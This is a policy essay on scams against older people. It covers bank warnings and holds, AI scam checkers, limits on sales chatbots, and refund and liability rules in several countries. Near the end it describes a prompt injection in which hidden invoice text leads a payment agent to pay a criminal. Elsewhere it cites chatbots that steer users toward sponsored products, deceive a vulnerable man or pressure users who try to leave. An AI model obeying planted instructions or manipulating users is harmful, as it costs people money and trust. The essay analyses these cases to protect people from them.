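The bank has the last chance to stop a fraud. In two months, customers of NAB, an Australian bank, abandoned payments worth A$48.5 million after seeing an alert, according to NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025). Some of these payments may have been legitimate, and some customers may have paid the scammer another way. NAB acknowledged in an earlier statement, *Payment prompts in digital banking help customers see potential scam red flags*, that many customers who see an alert still complete the payment. In a survey reported by Finextra, only a third of UK adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying.

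A randomised trial would show how many payments the warnings themselves stop. One registered trial, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, compares an ordinary payment process with versions that include tips or a visual warning. But it uses a simulated app, so participants won't have a scammer on the phone telling them to ignore the warning.

A delay doesn't depend on the customer reading anything. It gives them time to calm down or talk to somebody, which should help most against time pressure. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that time pressure was the tactic most clearly associated with paying. However, the study relied on victims' own accounts, and it recommends randomised experiments on cooling-off periods.

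Singapore's major banks can hold or reject online transfers that total more than half of an account's balance within 24 hours if the account holds at least S$50,000, according to CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud*. A bank could stop someone with S$60,000 from sending S$35,000, but it could not use this rule to stop the same person from sending S$10,000 a day for three days.

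Holds also affect honest customers. In a New Zealand case described in Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman*, a bank refused to transfer $500,000 for a purchase of gold because it suspected a scam. The customer complained that he had to pay more for the gold because the exchange rate changed during the delay. The ombudsman scheme found that the bank was entitled to make the checks, but the customer accepted $1,500 for the way the bank had explained them. Buying gold is a legal investment and also a common demand from scammers, so a bank can't always tell from the payment alone whether a customer is being scammed.

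Banks can also contact likely victims directly. In May and June 2026, Singapore's police and five banks sent text alerts to more than 3,300 customers. In *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026), the Singapore Police Force claims to have prevented over S$38 million in losses. If each of the 600-odd foiled attempts involved one customer, the alerts stopped a scam for fewer than one in five recipients. The rest may not have been targets of a scam, or may have ignored the alert.

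Scam cases in Singapore fell by 14.4% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and losses fell by 17.9%, according to Bernama's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026). Older people may not have shared in the improvement. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports that people aged 65 and over made up almost 15% of victims in 2025, up from 8.4% in 2024. Unless the total number of victims fell by more than about 44% over the same period, the number of older victims rose.

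One possible reason is that scammers have adapted. Fintech News Singapore reports that callers posing as investigators now press victims to withdraw cash, buy gold bars or hand over valuables in person, which avoids limits on online transfers. Bank staff might still detect the scam when a customer withdraws a large amount of cash, but only if they know what to ask and the customer hasn't rehearsed an answer.

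### Bringing in a relative

A relative told about a suspicious call or payment can judge it calmly because the scammer isn't pressuring them. In South Korea, SK Telecom has launched a service that alerts family members when its AI detects a suspicious call, according to the OECD's *SK Telecom Launches AI-Driven Family Alert System to Prevent Voice Phishing* (2026). Unlike the family checks that LaRubbio and colleagues describe, an automatic alert doesn't depend on the older person becoming suspicious, so it could be especially useful for people with dementia.

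It would also help victims who tell nobody, as was the case for most of those in the mail-fraud trial. But SK Telecom's launch does not show that families respond in time, and some older people will not want their children to know who they talk to. Relatives can also be taking the money themselves, so banks need a way to act without involving them. About half of US states let banks delay payments when they suspect that someone is exploiting an older customer, according to a report on the FTC's website.

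### Asking an AI whether a message is a scam

Scam checkers use AI to give a second opinion. 2Life Communities, which provides affordable housing for older people near Boston, trained 102 residents to use an app called SeniorShield. They upload a suspicious email or text, and the app gives a verdict, a reason and advice. Residents who don't want the app can text a screenshot to a phone number instead.

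Residents have submitted 682 messages, according to LeadingAge, an American association of non-profit services for older people. The app classified 204 as scams and 184 as suspicious. Three-quarters of residents wanted to keep using it. However, the pilot had no control group, and LeadingAge doesn't report how often the app's classifications were correct.

LeadingAge claims that the app protected residents from potential losses of $7,854,000. Like KT, LeadingAge multiplied the number of scams detected (204) by the average loss among people who report a fraud ($38,500). That comes to $77,000 for each resident in the pilot, an implausible sum for people in affordable housing. Residents also chose which messages to check, so they already had doubts about most of them. The app may have reduced their worry and saved staff time, but someone who fully believes a scammer has no reason to use it.

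OpenAI and AARP's technology programme run a project to help older people use AI, which includes a video on spotting scams with ChatGPT, courses online and in person, and grants to local organisations. BetaNews' *OpenAI partners with AARP for new AI training* also mentions annual surveys of how older Americans use AI. These surveys could show whether more people consult ChatGPT, but not whether they lose less money to scams.

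Another chatbot, SeniorSafeAI, is still in testing. In a demonstration described in the University of South Florida's *USF doctoral student helps develop AI tool to help seniors spot scams*, a volunteer asked about an email from a stranger who had praised her looks. The chatbot correctly identified a likely romance scam. But she had already seen through the flattery, which she called insulting, and wanted to know how to get rid of the sender.

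The detector built by Adnan and colleagues analyzes a whole conversation instead of a single message. It keeps a running summary and looks for changes such as a new identity, a move to another app or a first request for money. This could help detect romance frauds that develop slowly. It classified 97.8% of 278 test conversations correctly.

Even at this accuracy, the detector could raise more false alarms than correct ones. If 5 of someone's 1,000 conversations were scams, and the detector misjudged 2.2% of scams and 2.2% of genuine conversations, it would catch nearly all 5 scams but also flag about 22 genuine conversations. Users in the researchers' own study reported more trust and self-confidence after trying the system, but that benefits them only if its verdicts are reliable in daily life.

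Relying on one AI to judge another has further risks. Two assistants built on the same model may make the same mistake. Criminals can test a message on a popular checker and rewrite it until it passes. A checker can assess only what the user gives it, so it could miss that an accurate recommendation leaves out a cheaper product. Even AI Watchdog, which had access to the whole conversation, gave many false alerts.

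Checking a message's details against outside sources is safer than judging its style. Adnan and colleagues added such a check to an existing detector, which had missed common phishing texts with professional wording, real links to a company's website and a false phone number. The added step looks up whether the contact details belong to the company. An older person can do the same check without AI by ringing the number on the back of their bank card.

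### Limits on chatbots that sell

In lawful selling, the company decides what its chatbot may do, so safeguards don't have to catch a criminal who can switch to another model. A limit on the chatbot protects every customer, including those who would forget a warning. Decent evidence supports some limits, while others have only been proposed.

| Limit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| No arguing for sponsored products | Large effect in the book experiment |
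| No pressure on users who say goodbye | Shorter chats in an experiment, and one app already does without it |
| Equal treatment of sponsored and other products | Correlations only |
| Audits of instructions and behaviour | Proposed |
| Training the model not to manipulate | Not tried in the selling experiments described here |

Separating recommendations from sponsorship has the best evidence. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot that argued for sponsored books steered people toward them by 41.2 points more than chance. The chatbot that only listed them first steered people by 6.8 points, about 83% less, whereas the warning and labels cut the steering by only about 14%. This compares two chatbots in an experiment, and a real company would have more reason to look for loopholes.

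A rule against particular tactics would be harder to write. For example, caveats about rival products may steer people towards the sponsored one, but some products deserve caveats. A company could require its chatbot to describe every product in the same format and at similar length, which would make one-sided treatment easier to spot. It is simpler to decide what a chatbot should do when a user says goodbye, because it can just reply politely, as the companion app Flourish already does.

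Outsiders would need an audit to check a promise like OpenAI's that ads don't influence answers. Reading a chatbot's hidden instructions could reveal an instruction to promote certain products, but not a tendency to favor them that the model picked up in training, for example because its developers rewarded it for sales. An auditor could detect both by asking the same shopping questions many times while randomly changing which products are sponsored, then comparing the answers. The auditor would have to keep the questions secret, because a company that knew them could prepare its chatbot for them, as Meta's staff cleaned up the results of searches they expected regulators to make.

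Companies could also train their models to avoid manipulation, using a second AI to score their replies. This has the same weakness as other AI checkers, because the model may learn to use tactics that the second AI misses, which could include faint praise. A better test would be whether customers end up with products that suit them, even when those are cheaper ones that earn the company nothing.

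## Who should carry the burden: legal duties and the arguments

More governments now require banks, phone companies and platforms to fight fraud, but they disagree about who should pay when a fraud succeeds. The UK makes banks refund most victims of payment fraud. Losses fell by about a fifth in the first year, though more recent figures are less encouraging. When the selling is lawful, regulators can act directly against the persuader, but the EU's ban on manipulative AI covers only practices likely to cause significant harm.

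### Refunds in the UK

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending the money themselves. Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund individuals, charities and very small businesses for most such losses, usually within five business days. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. If a 75-year-old woman sends £10,000 to a man posing as a builder, her bank may hold back up to £100 of the refund. If it holds back the full £100, she gets £9,900 and each bank pays £4,950.

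The rule doesn't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and banks don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. A bank can also refuse if the customer was careless, for example by ignoring a specific warning. But it can't refuse for carelessness, or hold back the £100, if the customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist. Age alone doesn't make a customer vulnerable under the rule. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found that the share of claims in which firms identified a vulnerable customer ranged from 2% to 38%, so two banks could easily reach different decisions about the same person with mild dementia.

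Frontier Economics found that the value of payment fraud, counted by the date it happened, was about 21% lower in the first year of mandatory refunds than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. There was no control group, because the rule applied to the whole market at once. But the firms that had been receiving the most fraud relative to their size improved the most. The five with the highest rates reduced them by 52% to 94%, and the five with the lowest by at most 23%. The firms with the highest rates also had the most to lose from paying half of each refund, so the pattern suggests that the rule caused part of the fall. It isn't proof, since a firm with an unusually bad 2023 might have improved anyway. The Payment Systems Regulator was less careful when it announced the results, describing the fall in the number of scams as "due to the policy".

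The benefits exceed the costs only narrowly. Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for reductions in fraud that victims had not yet reported. With that addition, it estimated that if the rule had caused all of the £39 million rise in fraud involving payments abroad, the result would lie between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Fraud through crypto exchanges grew even more, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, but it was already growing before the rule began.

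Later figures suggest the improvement may not have lasted. In the first half of 2026, losses rose by 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, and cases rose by 25%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The data come from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which counts cases when banks close them and includes payments abroad. Some of the increase in losses may therefore come from old investment frauds, which can take a year and a half to be discovered. Such delays can't explain most of the extra cases, because 69% of all cases were purchase scams, and people usually notice fairly soon when goods don't arrive.

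Bank refunds to victims rose from 54% to 65% of all losses. The PSR (2026) reports 88%, but that excludes claims that don't qualify, which made up about 137,000 of the 438,000 claims in the first 18 months. The regulator has scheduled a consultation on changes for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027.

### Other ways to divide duties and losses

The table compares the UK's rules with those elsewhere.

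| | Who must act | Who bears the victim's loss | Status in December 2026 | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK refunds | Banks and other payment firms | The two banks, half each, within limits | In force since October 2024 | Losses about 21% lower in the first year |
| UK advertising code | The largest social media and search platforms | No refunds from platforms | Draft, final version due by mid-2027 | None yet |
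| Australia | Banks, phone companies and platforms | Firms that failed in their duties | Most duties start on 31 March 2027 | None yet |
| Singapore | Banks and phone companies | A bank or phone company that failed, otherwise the customer | In force since December 2024 | No separate estimate |
| EU payment rules | Banks and platforms | The bank in some cases, sometimes the platform | Agreed in November 2025, not yet applicable | None yet |
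| US proposals | Banks and platforms | Usually the victim under existing law | No general federal duty to refund | None yet |

British banks complain that they pay for frauds that start elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58% of UK payment fraud cases began on online platforms and 16% on phone networks. Ofcom's draft code would give the largest platforms duties too. Ofcom proposes nearly 40 measures, including checks that new advertisers work for the businesses they claim to represent and that anyone advertising investments has legal permission to do so. Platforms would also have to ban fraudulent advertisers, keep them from returning, and test whether criminals can misuse any AI tools they offer for making advertisements.

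No major platform does all of this now, according to Ofcom's consultation document. Once Parliament approves the code, Ofcom could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, whichever is greater. A fine that large could change a platform's calculations, since Meta once projected that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue. But the code covers only paid advertisements on very large services. It would not cover a fake shop that a chatbot recommends without payment, and scammers could move to smaller sites.

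Australia has gone further by putting all three industries under one law, the Scams Prevention Framework. Businesses in these industries will have to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin (2026), says that businesses could face civil penalties of up to A$50 million per breach and that victims will be able to sue. Victims can also complain to the business and then to an ombudsman scheme, which is due to start hearing scam complaints in March 2027. Guidelines will help divide the cost when more than one business is at fault.

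An Australian victim's refund will therefore depend on whether a firm broke its duties, whereas a British victim doesn't have to show that a bank did anything wrong. The Australian approach is fairer to firms that did all they could, but it is harder on victims. An 80-year-old who has lost her savings may have to wait while a bank, a phone company and a platform argue over how much each owes. In the UK, firms settle 82% of claims within five business days. The Australian government has proposed automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000, which would help many victims but not those who lose their savings.

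Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework also depends on fault. The bank pays the whole loss if it failed in one of its duties, such as sending an alert about a transfer or imposing a 12-hour wait after someone sets up a new security token. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed in one, such as blocking texts from unauthorised senders, the phone company pays. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers only phishing in which a criminal obtains someone's login details and takes the money. A retired man who sends his savings to someone posing as his girlfriend gets nothing, because he made the payment himself. Scam losses in Singapore have fallen, but police and banks introduced several other measures too, so the fall can't be attributed to this framework in particular.

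The EU's new payment rules will make banks refund customers when a criminal impersonates the bank, provided the customers report the fraud to the bank and the police. Banks will also be liable for losses if they lacked proper fraud controls. They can then recover the money from platforms that knew about the fraudulent content and left it online. The refund guarantee will often not cover romance and investment fraud. More than 10% of people in Ireland reported being a victim of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026).

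US federal law protects people against unauthorised transfers, but generally not against payments they were deceived into making. The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, a 2024 bill, would have covered these payments and split the cost between the sending and receiving banks. Congress did not pass it before the session ended. A later Senate proposal, the SCAM Act, would require platforms to verify advertisers.

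### Would the EU's AI law stop steering?

All these rules are written for cases where someone has committed a crime. When a company's own chatbot steers a customer, there may be no crime, but regulators can identify the company and tell it what its chatbot may not do. Article 5 of the EU AI Act contains the most direct bans, which have applied since February 2025.

The ban on manipulation applies only if an AI system meets all of these conditions:

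- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It applies when a system exploits that vulnerability and materially distorts behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm, even if the system uses no deceptive technique. The system has to exploit something that comes with age, such as declining memory, so being old is not enough for protection. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to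 target them with deceptive offers or scams. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Ordinary steering usually wouldn't cause the significant harm that the Act's ban requires. The chatbot that promoted sponsored books while hiding its intent arguably used a manipulative technique, and it clearly changed what people chose, but choosing a different book doesn't cause significant harm. The ban probably also wouldn't cover an assistant that talks a pensioner into a hearing aid costing €200 more than a suitable alternative. It might apply if the assistant sold her a €5,000 device that didn't help, or a loan against her house. Under the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, so the ban might also cover a companion app that isolates a lonely user over a year.

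A cognitively impaired New Jersey man died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. Because of that deception, a similar case in Europe would come much closer to a violation. The company could not defend itself just by saying that it intended no harm, because the technique's effect can be enough without intent. A regulator would still have to show that the technique was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

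Consumer law may do more about everyday selling because it has no such harm threshold. EU law bans traders from misleading customers or hiding important information if this is likely to change what they buy. If a trader could foresee that a practice is likely to affect people who are vulnerable because of their age, a regulator judges it by its effect on an average member of that group. An assistant that hides its commission on a hearing aid could well break this law. If it discloses the commission but describes every rival product a little less warmly, a breach is much harder to establish. Labels alone also did little to protect shoppers, so legislators would need a more specific rule to stop this kind of steering, such as a ban on arguing for sponsored products in answers that look like advice.

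### The case for moving the burden to firms

A bank can change its checks to protect millions of customers at once, including people who would never sign up for a course or have never heard of the refund rule. UK payment fraud fell by roughly a fifth after refunds became mandatory, about the same as the reductions in the two field trials of scam training. The trials provide stronger evidence because they had control groups, but getting their effect across a whole country would mean training everyone and continuing to remind them.

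Training also tends to miss the people who need it most. Someone with dementia may forget the lesson, and people in their eighties who don't use the internet may never hear of the training. Duties on firms also have gaps, such as cash handed over in person and payments to crypto exchanges, but it is easier to extend a rule to cover these than to help someone with memory loss retain a lesson.

Liability also gives a firm a reason to prevent fraud. Economists who study law often argue that the party able to prevent a harm most cheaply should bear its cost. That is rarely the older person who answers the phone, because they see one call while the phone company sees thousands from the same number. The same reasoning counts against making banks cover all the losses. A platform that can reject a scam advertisement before anyone sees it may be able to prevent the fraud more cheaply than a bank can,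 but it pays nothing towards a British victim's refund.

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein make a more political argument in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*. An i-frame approach to a problem focuses on individual choices, while an s-frame approach focuses on the system of rules and incentives. Chater and Loewenstein had both worked on ways to improve individual choices, and they concluded that the effects were usually small and that the focus on individuals distracted from reform. They argue that companies have encouraged this focus, as when the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint. In experiments by Loewenstein and two colleagues, people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge towards green energy.

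Scam training could have the same effect. Google's Jigsaw helped make the best-known prebunking videos, and OpenAI supports courses for older people, so companies that might face new duties also help pay for education. This doesn't show that the education has delayed any law. Ofcom has tested a game about romance fraud and drafted rules for platforms, so a regulator can do both. Exaggerated claims for training are the greater danger. In the carbon tax experiments, people's support for the tax recovered when they learned how little the nudge would achieve. A minister who believes a game makes people six times better at spotting scams may see less need for a law than one who knows how much of the effect is gone after a month.

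### What training can still add

The objection that criminals ignore the law is only a partial one, because legal duties also bind the banks and platforms they use, which do not ignore it. The objection is stronger when criminals can avoid regulated firms. Scammers in Singapore now ask for cash and gold, and UK losses have grown on payments that the refund rule excludes. In these cases, the judgement of the victim or a relative may be the only protection.

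New channels also appear faster than governments can regulate them. Ofcom's code comes from a law passed in 2023 and will not be final until 2027. Sometimes training can't keep up either. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a small business that lets an AI agent pay its routine invoices. A criminal hides text in an invoice telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the criminal. The owner never sees the text, so no course on spotting manipulation could have helped.

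The owner might not get a refund either. British law has separate protections for payments the customer didn't authorise and payments a criminal tricked a person into making. A bank could argue that the owner authorised this payment by giving the agent permission to settle invoices. The rule for tricked payments covers deception of a consumer, but here the criminal deceived software. An older person who asks an agent to pay the household bills could run into the same problem. Governments need to decide who pays for agents' mistakes before agents become common.

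Education can also help people use the protection they already have. According to Frontier Economics, only 24% of UK consumers knew about the refund rule in January 2025, and only half of victims asked for their money back. A lesson that tells older people to report a fraud immediately and claim a refund could help some of them more than another list of warning signs.

### Moral hazard, cost and blocked payments

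The usual economic objection to refunds is moral hazard, the risk that people become careless when somebody else pays for their mistakes. British firms rejected 3% of claims over 18 months, and 2% in the latest quarter, because the customer had not taken enough care. These low rates are weak evidence against moral hazard, since banks told Frontier Economics that they find this ground for refusal hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. Low awareness of the refund rule is a better reason to doubt that it has made people careless, since people can't take more risks because of a refund they have never heard of. But carelessness could increase as the rule becomes better known.

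Victims have good reasons to be careful even if they get a full refund. In a survey cited by Frontier Economics, 85% of victims reported long-term effects, and victims often feel shame and lose trust in others. Firms can be careless too. If victims bear all the losses, a platform can earn money from a scam advertisement without paying for the damage it causes.

Cost is a weaker objection than the total suggests, at least for banks. Frontier Economics' estimate of £44 million to £56 million comes to about £1 a year for each adult in the UK. But the burden is uneven. At one firm, the rise in refund costs equalled 2.6% of revenue, which could seriously hurt a small company competing with large banks. Ofcom expects the cost of its proposals for platforms to be substantial but justified by the harm that fraud does.

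Blocked honest payments may be the most serious objection to making banks refund fraud, because nobody counts them properly. Frontier Economics found that customers faced more checks and delays, mainly on payments that banks considered risky. Bank transfers as a whole continued to grow, so customers haven't abandoned them, but that growth doesn't show how many people missed a deadline or lost a house purchase because a bank stopped an honest payment. A bank that has to refund every fraud but owes little for a wrongful delay will tend to block too much. Governments could correct this by making banks report how many honest payments they stop and compensate customers for long delays.

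### Protecting people who want to decide for themselves

Banks could reduce their losses by setting low payment limits for everyone over a certain age, but this would be unfair to most of the people it affected. Older Americans are less likely than younger ones to report losing money to fraud, and people in their fifties also lose large sums. A limit starting at age 65 would restrict a retired accountant who has never fallen for a scam and do nothing for a 58-year-old who is about to send his pension to a fake investment adviser.

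Liability could make such treatment more tempting. UK banks have to refund vulnerable customers even if the customers were careless, so a bank might serve fewer of them or question more of their payments. Frontier Economics found that potentially vulnerable customers were among those who faced extra checks. Some of those checks will have saved people's money, but others will have made competent adults justify legitimate payments to a stranger, such as money to help a grandchild buy a car.

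Basing checks on the payment is fairer than basing them on the customer's age. A first transfer to a new account that would empty someone's savings is suspicious at any age. Banks can also offer voluntary limits, or let customers name a relative to contact if something looks wrong. Someone who chooses a limit at 70 is deciding for themselves how to be protected at 85.

Voluntary limits don't solve the hardest cases, in which a victim trusts the scammer more than the bank. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict the account of a person who seems about to pay a scammer and won't listen to warnings. The first order lasts up to 30 days, the police can extend it, and the person can still ask for money to live on. The law applies to adults of any age. Overriding a competent adult's wishes is a serious step, and the police will sometimes be wrong. But a month's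 delay usually does less damage than losing a lifetime's savings, and the owner can decide again once the scammer has less influence. The law is easier to defend if the police use it rarely and the person can appeal quickly.

The objection about freedom is much weaker against rules for selling. A rule that stops a shopping assistant from arguing for sponsored hearing aids doesn't block anyone's payment, and the customer can still buy any model, including the sponsored one. It restricts only the company and helps customers choose for themselves.
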